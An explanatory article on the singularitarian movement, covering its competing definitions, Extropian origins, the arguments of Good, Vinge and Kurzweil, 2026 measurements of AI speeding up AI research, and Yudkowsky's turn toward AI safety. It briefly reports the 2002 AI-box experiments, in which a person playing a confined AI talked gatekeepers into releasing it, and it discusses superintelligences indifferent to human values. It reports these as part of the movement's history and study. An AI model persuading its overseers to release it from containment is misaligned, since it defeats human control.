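# Singularitarian movements: their beliefs, members, funding and influence on the technology industry

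## What is a singularitarian?

Singularitarians believe that people can and should build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that anyone who agrees ought to help. The movement grew in the 1990s out of small circles of transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. It took definite shape in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a twenty-year-old self-taught American writer on AI, published a statement of its principles and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

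Few people were willing to call themselves singularitarians, as Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) remarked, and few do now. The ideas have spread much further than the label, so what people call themselves is a poor guide to who belongs. Deciding who belongs therefore requires a definition, and there are several.

### Superintelligence, AGI and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the British futurist David Wood contrasts how narrow AI and AGI handle surprises. A narrow system can fail when it meets something its training did not cover. An AGI would have as much common sense and general knowledge as any human, and would cope with the unexpected at least as well as people do.

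A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described one, which he called an "ultraintelligent machine", and pointed out that it could design better machines than itself, which would set off an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence does not have to be a computer program by this definition, and early singularitarians were also thinking of human brains enhanced by surgery or electronics.

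The singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast that people can no longer predict or direct it. The metaphor goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching a "singularity" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to superhuman minds. He had found, when extrapolating technology for his fiction, that the extrapolation broke down wherever it produced an intelligence greater than his own. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) told a conference that the essential change is the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

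Other writers use the word for other things. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went through the literature and found nine overlapping meanings. The list in Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, runs as follows:

- accelerating technological change
- technology that speeds up the making of better technology
- an intelligence explosion
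- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which nobody can predict
- a shift to a new form of organisation, for example from humans to posthumans
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
- the inflexion point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow
- progress that becomes infinite in a finite time

Sandberg notes that hardly anybody defends the last of these. Several of the others are broadly compatible, and Vinge used more than one in a single essay, but some conflict. For example, the inflexion point is where acceleration ends, but people who use "singularity" to mean accelerating change may see no end to it.

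Sandberg thought that most uses of "singularity" fall into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had already divided them in much the same way, and LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, links each "school" to one person: Ray Kurzweil to accelerating change, Vinge to the horizon, and Good to the explosion. The first two are hard to reconcile, because plotting curves of progress decades ahead is the kind of forecasting that Vinge thought would fail.

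Kurzweil, an American inventor and the best-known populariser of the singularity, has changed how he defines it. He first described it as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his 2024 book, as quoted in Human Life Review, he uses the word for an event, the merging of people with AI through virtual neurons in the cloud.

This looseness matters more now that the heads of AI companies use the word in public. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity had come, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026). That December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), which adds that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Unless a speaker says which of the nine meanings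 they intend, nobody can check whether the singularity has begun.

### How the word changed hands

Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Plus was an Extropian, a member of a mostly libertarian transhumanist group that had begun to organise in the late 1980s and was fond of new words. The Observer (1995) reported that the Extropians had their own greetings, handshakes and small dictionary, and listed Plus among the notable members.

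The word "singularitarian" was hardly used for most of a decade after Plus coined it. When Max More, the Extropians' leading thinker, updated the group's glossary, he kept "evoluture" (an organism produced by evolution), which Plus had coined in 1991, but mentioned "singularitarian" only as one of the obvious terms still to add (More, 2001). By then, according to his own account quoted on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky had decided to build a movement, asked Plus for ownership of the word and received it.

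In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) changed the meaning of both halves of the word. He used "Singularity" for the event itself rather than the idea, and "-arian" for someone who acts for a thing rather than someone who believes in it. A singularitarian became "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Yudkowsky clearly meant this to apply to himself. *The Plan to Singularity*, an essay from the same period, sketches a complete path to the event, announces his intention to spend his life making it happen, and invites readers to join a mailing list.

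Kurzweil loosened the word again in 2005. In the chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines a singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. A singularitarian in this sense need not take any action, or even approve of the singularity. Others later used the word for anyone who predicts a singularity, according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

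Later definitions moved even further from the activist one. Wood, who has "singularitarian" printed on a business card, uses the word for someone who believes that AGI is possible, that it could come within a few decades, that it would fundamentally change human existence, that people would find it very hard to control, that some outcomes would be terrible and that others would be profoundly good. A person can hold all six opinions and still want nobody to build AGI. *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a hostile critic, lists three "dogmas" of singularitarianism. They include the belief that superintelligence may well come to dominate humanity and the duty to make sure that it either never arrives or turns out benign. This definition goes further than Wood's by making fear of superintelligence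 part of the creed. Floridi counted Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as recent converts because of their warnings.

### The Singularitarian Principles

Only the activist definition picks out people who are trying to bring about the singularity. Yudkowsky dated the document 1 January 2000 and revised it in April 2001. Four of its nine principles are requirements for being a singularitarian, and the other five only describe what most members thought.

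The principle called Singularity concerns what a person believes about the event, and it allows a wide range of views. One singularitarian might expect economic growth fast enough to end poverty and hunger, another might expect the whole planet to become computing machinery with every human mind uploaded into it, and a third might refuse to predict at all. Yudkowsky argued that all of them should act in roughly the same way in the meantime. The principle excludes only people whose focus is neither greater-than-human intelligence nor some comparably drastic technological change, such as someone interested only in space travel.

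The activism requirement excludes anyone who thinks a singularity likely, or even certain, but leaves it to others. Yudkowsky treated activism as a matter of degree. He gave rough scores of 25% for helping when the occasion arises, 50% for looking for occasions, and 80% for planning and creating them. Because talent and circumstances limit what people can do, someone who is willing to help can still qualify while waiting for something useful to do.

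Under the Ultratechnology principle, the singularity is a natural event that technology triggers. This excludes magic: "If you do it by chanting a spell, it's magic," Yudkowsky wrote. It also excludes a new philosophy of life that supposedly makes its followers wiser than human, since the improvement has to involve hardware. Yudkowsky did not mind if a singularitarian believed that the singularity was humanity's moral destiny or would trigger Armageddon, as long as they kept quiet about the belief and kept it out of the engineering.

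Globalism, the subtlest of the four, excludes anyone who wants a private singularity, such as a person who hopes to be the first human mind uploaded into a computer, gain control of everything and leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky compared such a person to a libertarian who wants liberty only for himself and might as well be a monarchist. A singularitarian must be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, whatever she thinks it will be, but she need not be kind. She may even expect the singularity to exterminate humanity, so long as she expects to die with the others. If she believes that the first group to build AI will control the universe, she must be willing to let another singularitarian get there first, which would disqualify a company founder who regarded a rival's success as simply a defeat.

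The five descriptive principles reflect the attitudes of the early movement. Three of them are the hope of endless growth for every human being (Apotheosis), a deep regard for intelligence as such (Intelligence), and the rule that nobody, including Yudkowsky, has authority over other singularitarians (Independence). Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, so humanity's best chance of survival is to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Under Nonsuppression, he opposed bans and regulation, even of nanotechnology, which he expected to cause a planetwide war. He has since turned against the race to build superintelligence and moved the document to a part of his website labelled "obsolete". Solidarity and Nonsuppression were never part of the definition, so a person can call for strict legal limits on AI, as Altman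 did in the same December interview, and still be a singularitarian in the sense of 2000.

### Expecting it, wanting it, working for it

The competing definitions mostly disagree because they test for different things. Plus and Wood ask what a person expects, and Yudkowsky asks what a person wants and does. Separating these gives three conditions, any of which can hold without the others:

- **Expecting:** the person thinks superintelligence will probably come.
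- **Wanting:** the person thinks that creating it is desirable.
- **Working or paying:** the person puts effort or money into bringing it about.

Yudkowsky groups contributing money with contributing effort. In his example, Alice has a million dollars, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill. All three share a goal that each holds as their own, so Alice is not Bob's patron and Carol is not his employee.

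Under the 2000 definition, a singularitarian must want superintelligence and work towards it. Expecting it matters less. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible would have no reason to work towards it, but Yudkowsky set no minimum probability. Anyone who both expects superintelligence and wants it built is a believer in superintelligence, a wider category that includes people who do nothing about it and people who have never heard the word "singularitarian".

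Four awkward cases show where the lines fall.

| Case | Expects it? | Wants it? | Works or pays for it? | Singularitarian in the sense of 2000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster who expects it and dreads it | Yes | No | No | No |
| An engineer who builds it only for the salary | Perhaps | No | Yes | No |
| An investor who wants it but doubts it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the money is for that purpose |
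| A safety researcher at a company that builds it | Usually | Varies | Yes, at least indirectly | Only if they want it |

The definitions disagree most about people who only forecast a singularity. Those given by Plus, Kurzweil, Wood and Floridi would all count such people as singularitarians. Critics often apply related labels just as broadly. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) places both Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares in the "TESCREAL movement", an acronym for seven ideologies including singularitarianism, although both men are known chiefly for warning about superintelligence. The grouping has some merit, since people who dread superintelligence and people who are building it often share assumptions and a history, but it obscures their disagreement over whether to build it. Some who dread a superintelligence built soon would also welcome one built later and with more care. Yudkowsky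 allowed for singularitarians who advocate only a particular kind of singularity, so these people meet the requirement of wanting one, though they are not, for now, working towards it.

An engineer who thinks superintelligence is desirable and also enjoys the pay is a singularitarian. Yudkowsky was explicit that selfish motives do not disqualify anyone ("You can be in it for the godhood"). An engineer who would leave an AI company for a better offer from an advertising firm doesn't qualify, because they lack the belief. *The Singularitarian Principles* says that such people can still get involved in the singularity. Both engineers write the same code, so what people do at an AI company is weak evidence of what they believe.

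The investor is the opposite case. An investor may think superintelligence is unlikely but so valuable that a small increase in its chances is worth a great deal of money. Such a person is a singularitarian without, strictly speaking, believing in superintelligence. If the same person invests because AI shares are going up, their case is the same as the engineer's.

Whether a safety researcher at an AI company counts as a singularitarian depends on whether they want superintelligence. Some join because they hope for a superintelligence that is good for humanity and think their work will make one possible. Yudkowsky had a similar aim with "Friendly AI", his name for a self-improving AI designed to remain good for humanity. Others would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, but expect that somebody will and want to limit the damage. Public statements do not always show which view a person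 holds, even when that person leads a company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the singularity is in its early stages. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes himself as both a narrator of events in AI and an agent behind them, and speaks of his own "culpability". He clearly expects very powerful AI and works towards it, but a sense of culpability is compatible both with wanting superintelligence and with having serious doubts about it.

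### Neighbouring movements

Singularitarians overlap with several other groups, and many individuals have belonged to two or three.

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Many would be satisfied with longer lives or better memories, even without superintelligence.

In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) calls extropianism a specific "brand" of transhumanism. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed*, describes its philosophy as roughly a mix of Nietzsche and Ayn Rand's hostility to the state. Yudkowsky acknowledged that singularitarianism descends from extropianism, but a singularitarian needs no particular opinion about government.

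The rationalist community formed around LessWrong and focuses on clear reasoning and the risks of AI. Many rationalists expect superintelligence, and a good number of them oppose building it under present conditions.

Effective altruists try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. They give large sums to work on AI risk, which competes with causes such as global health for their funding.

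Effective accelerationists (e/acc), who appeared online in 2022, want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Yudkowsky held similar views on both points in 2000, though an accelerationist may care mainly about economic growth and have no settled view on superintelligence.

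## Why do they expect machines to improve so fast?

Most believers in superintelligence expect it within decades, and many expect progress to become extremely fast once machines can do the research. Three writers supplied the main arguments. I. J. Good argued from what a very intelligent machine could do, and Ray Kurzweil argued from how technology had progressed in the past. Vernor Vinge used both kinds of argument and added a claim about human rivalry.

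### Good's intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that would outdo people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better successor than people could, and the successor could do the same again. Good concluded that human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

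This reasoning works for the first successor. After that, it assumes that each machine improves on the last by enough, and soon enough, to keep the process going, which Good did not show. A machine might be twice as good at design as its predecessor, while the next improvement is three times as hard to make as the last. Progress would continue, but each generation would take longer than the one before.

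Good's dates were much too early. In 1962 he guessed that such a computer would arrive by 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter by the science writer Adam Becker (2025) that criticizes Kurzweil. By 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that the computer would arrive before the end of the century. He also believed that its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought.

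### Vinge's three mechanisms

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) combined Good's argument with a forecast. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by the Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini, identifies three mechanisms in Vinge's essay: acceleration, explosion and competition.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for three decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

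Vinge explained the explosion with an analogy from evolution. Animals often adapt to a problem no faster than natural selection can change them. Humans can try out an action in their heads first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds that could run such trials far faster still would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals, and would create even more intelligent minds in even less time.

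Vinge added competition to the argument. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

He also described how the runaway might never begin. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and improvements in hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s.

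### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues from history that technology improves exponentially, by the same factor in each equal period, because people use each generation of tools to make the next. In his account, any single technology improves slowly, then very fast, then hardly at all as the method runs out, a pattern called an S-curve. By then people have found another method, which starts a new S-curve at a higher level. Together the S-curves form an exponential curve.

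Computing is his best example. He took 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. Engineers had moved from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits, and growth had continued through every change and sped up. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, to end by 2019. Given this history, that did not trouble him, because he thought three-dimensional circuits would take over.

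To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 20 million billion calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. He hoped to get the software he would also need by scanning the brain and copying its design. His two best-known dates are 2029, when he expects AI to be able to do everything a human can, and 2045, the singularity, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite, though the steepest part of the curve will look like a break to people with today's brains.

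### What the explosion depends on

A single equation covers slow progress, steady exponential growth and an explosion:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the machines' capability, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the pace at the start. The exponent p measures how strongly the speed of improvement depends on the capability already reached. More capable machines do research faster, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, and p is the net result of these two effects. At p = 0 they cancel out, and more capable machines improve no faster than less capable ones. The table starts from I = 1, with k = 0.5 a year.

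| p | When capability doubles, improvement becomes | Length of the first three doublings | Capability after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3 years | about 12 |
| 1 | twice as fast | 1.4 years each | about 148 |
| 2 | four times as fast | 12, 6 and 3 months | infinite after two years |

In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips or energy, has to stop the growth before the two years are up.

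People argue about p because it determines whether growth runs away, while k affects only the timing. With p = 2, making k one tenth as large delays the explosion from two years to twenty. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Any value above 1 eventually produces runaway growth, even p = 1.1, which takes twenty years with the original k. Two people can therefore agree about what today's machines can do and still make opposite forecasts, because they differ slightly over p, which nobody has measured well.

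In his basic model, the case p = 1, Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so both grow exponentially. To match the acceleration in his data, he adds exponentially growing spending on computers, which makes the growth rate itself rise. The resulting curve is steeper than any ordinary exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

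Intelligence has no agreed unit. Becker points out that without one, it is unclear what it would mean for one computer to be twice as intelligent as another. So p has a definite value only for a particular measurement, such as calculations per second or a test score.

### Objections and replies

Economists have found diminishing returns in the industry that Kurzweil used as his main example. In their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Across the American economy, research effort has to double every thirteen years to keep growth constant. Becker concludes that Moore's law is an example of diminishing returns.

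One reply is that companies had to find and train all those extra people, whereas anyone with one AI that is good at research and enough chips can run thousands of copies. The difficulty also grew much more slowly than the chips improved. The number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold over the same period, and eighteen is roughly the fifth root of two million. If chips had designed their own successors, and their research output had risen faster than the fifth root of their power, Moore's law would have sped up and p would have been above 1 despite the diminishing returns. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for an explosion, because the engineers of 2014 also had far better computers, so the problems had probably become more than eighteen times as hard. Still, an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find.

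Hardware has physical limits as well. Silicon atoms are about 0.2 nanometres across, so transistors cannot keep shrinking, and the carbon-nanotube computers that Kurzweil expected to replace silicon have not arrived. Kurzweil himself predicted the end of Moore's law, so his forecast depends on a new S-curve always turning up in time. Becker uses the speed of travel as an example of a trend that stalled. Trains overtook horses, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets followed, each faster than the last, but nobody has travelled faster than the crew of Apollo 10, who reached 24,816 miles per hour in 1969.

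Faster-than-exponential growth can also slow down. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois noticed that the human population had been growing this way for two thousand years. They jokingly calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth was already slowing by 1964, and the date passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

Kurzweil answers that technology, unlike a population running out of food, draws on the tools from the previous stage and on human ingenuity, which he calls "relatively unbounded". He also expects no shortage of matter or energy for computing this century. Both sides accept that the curve must bend somewhere, but they disagree about whether that will happen near human level or far above it. Past data cannot settle this, because the first half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose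 data Kurzweil used, has argued for years that humanity is in the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they differ only about how long the levelling-off will take. Modis has also misjudged a ceiling. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini put it at around 92% in the United States twenty years later.

Experiments may limit the speed of improvement more than chips do. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person may still have to wait weeks for a trial training run to finish. It could make up for some of the delay by choosing its experiments better.

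The objection about data points applies mainly to Kurzweil's longest chart, which shows milestones arriving ever faster from the first living cells to the computer. Becker objects that Kurzweil picked biological events that led to humans and left out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease. People remember the recent past in more detail, so any list of milestones tends to include more recent ones. Kurzweil found the same pattern in lists from fifteen other sources, but this is weak support because the people who compiled them were looking back from much the same point in history.

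Kurzweil's chart of computers is easier to defend because it plots something measurable. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he asks a critic whether any calculating device of about 1901 could offer better value than one of 2001, and says that adding more machines only makes the separate S-curves easier to see. That is a good defence of the chart as a record of the twentieth century, but it gives much less reason to expect the next technology to arrive on schedule.

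### From forecast to inevitability

Fisher and Severini examine how a forecast with this many uncertain steps comes to be treated as a certainty. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and divide them into weak and strong by how sure they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist. He noted that the forecast requires current trends to continue and superintelligence to be possible, and he thought both likely but neither guaranteed. Kurzweil is a strong one. He traces his law back to the Big Bang and describes the singularity as humanity's destiny, thereby treating a trend that could stop as inevitable. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, doesn't appeal to a cosmic law, but Fisher and Severini think he treats "technology" as a force with its own fate.

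A forecast can also gain authority as people repeat it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, which pointed to human-level machine intelligence by about the middle of the century. Roughly 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these experts had absorbed singularitarian ideas, though they do not show where the respondents got their opinions. If the suspicion is correct, the surveys repeated the old argument and only looked like independent evidence.

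People who believe that AGI is inevitable feel pressure to build it first, since holding back would only change who gets there. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Vinge had treated competition as a reason to believe in the singularity, and Fisher and Severini add that this belief also causes competition. If they are right, doubt could slow the process down, which Vinge's argument rules out.

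They also thought that science could not settle the underlying questions. It has since become possible to measure one part of the dispute, whether AI is already speeding up AI research.

### The evidence of 2026

The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's best estimate is a factor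 of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration.

The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

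If p is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year. If p is above 1, that percentage rises as the models improve, so one would expect a doubled pace, provided that the index tracks proportional gains in capability. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI may have automated only the easiest part of the research, in which case the pace would settle at its new level. A second rise in the pace as the models improve further would be much stronger evidence of an explosion.

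Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has estimated how much extra research work a doubling in the pace of progress implies. Capability comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra (2026) raises this to about ten in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

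Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the same calculation, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress because experiments slow research down.

Choosing better experiments would loosen that limit. Researchers could test whether a model chooses better ones by letting it design experiments for a fixed program to run, then comparing its progress with that of human experts given the same computing power.

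Good's intelligence explosion also requires machines that can invent new methods, and a doubled pace does not show that they can. Models could greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments well while people still supplied the ideas.

If the naive extrapolation held, superintelligence would arrive by late 2027, within Vinge's window and about two years before Kurzweil expected AI even to match people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's figures similarly. But he allows that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, and that AI companies could stop or be stopped, which Vinge ruled out in 1993.

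## Where did the movement come from, and what became of it?

The movement grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine about life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and alternatives to government. Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in southern California, published fifty copies in 1988. Bell had coined the title as the opposite of "entropy".

### The Extropians

More, originally Max O'Connor, had come from Oxford to take a doctorate in philosophy. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), he chose his new name to remind himself "always to improve, never to be static". James Hughes is an American sociologist and left-wing transhumanist with little sympathy for the Extropians' politics.

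More and Bell later founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to Hughes and in 1990 according to the institute. They had no money. More says in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that this was before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement.

Their mailing list opened in 1991 and reached far more people than the institute did. Thousands subscribed over its first ten years, and the archive behind LessWrong's *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds about 256,000 messages. Hughes writes that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one. The Extropians included Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research; Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology; the economist Robin Hanson; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. More also says that Hal Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. Finney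 received the first bitcoin payment, but nobody has established who designed the currency.

In a poll of the list in early 2002, over 80% of respondents were male, over half were under thirty, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, wrote that the Extropians wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel recalls a friend in the group saying, only half in jest, that air should be metered and that anyone who could not pay should suffocate. More, however, moderated his views. In 2000 he replaced his principle of "Spontaneous Order", which Hughes traces to Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand, with "Open Society", which favours the rule of law. He also denied that extropianism was libertarian, though Hughes found that most Extropians still were.

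The Extropians often argued about what would happen once machines overtook people. At their first conference, in 1994, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote on why robots would inevitably supersede humans. By 1996 members had already been through much of today's debate about AI and human extinction. Hughes reports that others usually dismissed such warnings, saying that the problems would be easy to fix or that the rewards justified the risk. In September 1998 their mailing list spent two weeks discussing Vinge's singularity, including whether people could understand posthumans any better than insects understand people.

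The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. Its president, Natasha Vita-More, told members in *Next Steps* that the institute considered its mission "essentially completed". By then it also had competitors. Transhumanists who disliked its libertarianism could join the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce had founded in the late 1990s. Those who cared most about the singularity could turn to Yudkowsky's institute.

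### An institute to build a superintelligence

Extropians wanted longer lives, better bodies, nanotechnology and uploaded minds, and most of them pursued whichever interested them. Yudkowsky thought a machine smarter than people could achieve all these goals, so building it should come first. He started a mailing list for singularitarians in March 1999. On 1 January 2000 he announced *The Plan to Singularity*, which had a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". He hoped open-source AI software would lead to an AI industry. The plan relied on a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. The plan went no further because Yudkowsky expected the AI to choose well.

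Discussions on the list led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, who initially funded it, and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). That September, Vita-More asked whether the institute's purpose was to research the coming singularity or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000): "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

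The institute built very little. In 2001 it began work on Flare, a programming language for AI, but cancelled the project in 2003. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky described its work at the time as analysis and its long-term purpose as bringing about the singularity directly (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*).

In 2002 Yudkowsky ran two experiments on whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. In each, he played the AI and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could refuse to release it. Both volunteers let him out. Two conversations with a human playing the AI are weak evidence about real AI, but they show that he had begun to worry about what a superintelligence would do.

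### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence because he believed it would be moral. In a series of essays from 2008, he described how he came to believe this and how he stopped.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs his argument of 1997. He did not know whether life had any meaning. If it had none, every outcome would have a value of zero:

expected value of an action = p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

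Here p is the probability that life has meaning. The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so it cannot favour one action over another, and people may as well act as if life has meaning. Yudkowsky argued that philosophers had failed to discover what the meaning was but a superintelligence could, so people should build one as fast as possible. His answer to the objection that it might wipe out humanity was that either doing so was right, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case there was nothing wrong with building a superintelligence.

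The arithmetic is fine, but Yudkowsky's answer to the objection leaves out a third possibility, that a superintelligence might understand human values and not care about them. He assumed that any mind able to work out what was right would be compelled to do it.

Yudkowsky was ready to accept the consequences of the singularity for himself and everyone else. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians that he was still sure superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity hardly depended on whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%.

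Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless, and so would have a reason to support a rival project. Atkins, who was funding the institute, was presumably one of them. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls feeling that someone who helps out of altruism should not come to regret it. He therefore set out to design a fallback morality in case superintelligences did not derive motives from pure logic. He expected a minor repair, but he now had to think in detail, for the first time, about how to put a morality into a machine. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) presented the resulting design.

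He still saw Friendly AI as only a precaution and kept arguing for speed. In 2002 he was comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which also produces intricate designs but cannot look ahead. He was also trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that, without a mind, narrowed down what could happen. This third case helped him notice that all three steer the future into a small range of outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

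An AI of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a ranking of those outcomes. If somebody changes the ranking, the AI will pursue different outcomes just as skilfully. Its intelligence doesn't make the ranking moral. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes re-examining his 1997 design and concluding that, so far as it made sense at all, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

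Eliezer Yudkowsky decided to stop trying to build AGI until he knew that it was safe. He had previously argued that if careful people slowed down to work on safety, careless ones would overtake them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that he had been comparing projects with one another when he should have asked whether any of them was good enough, since even the best project in the world could kill everyone. Stopping meant admitting that he was not ready to write code, which lost a person a lot of status among AGI researchers.

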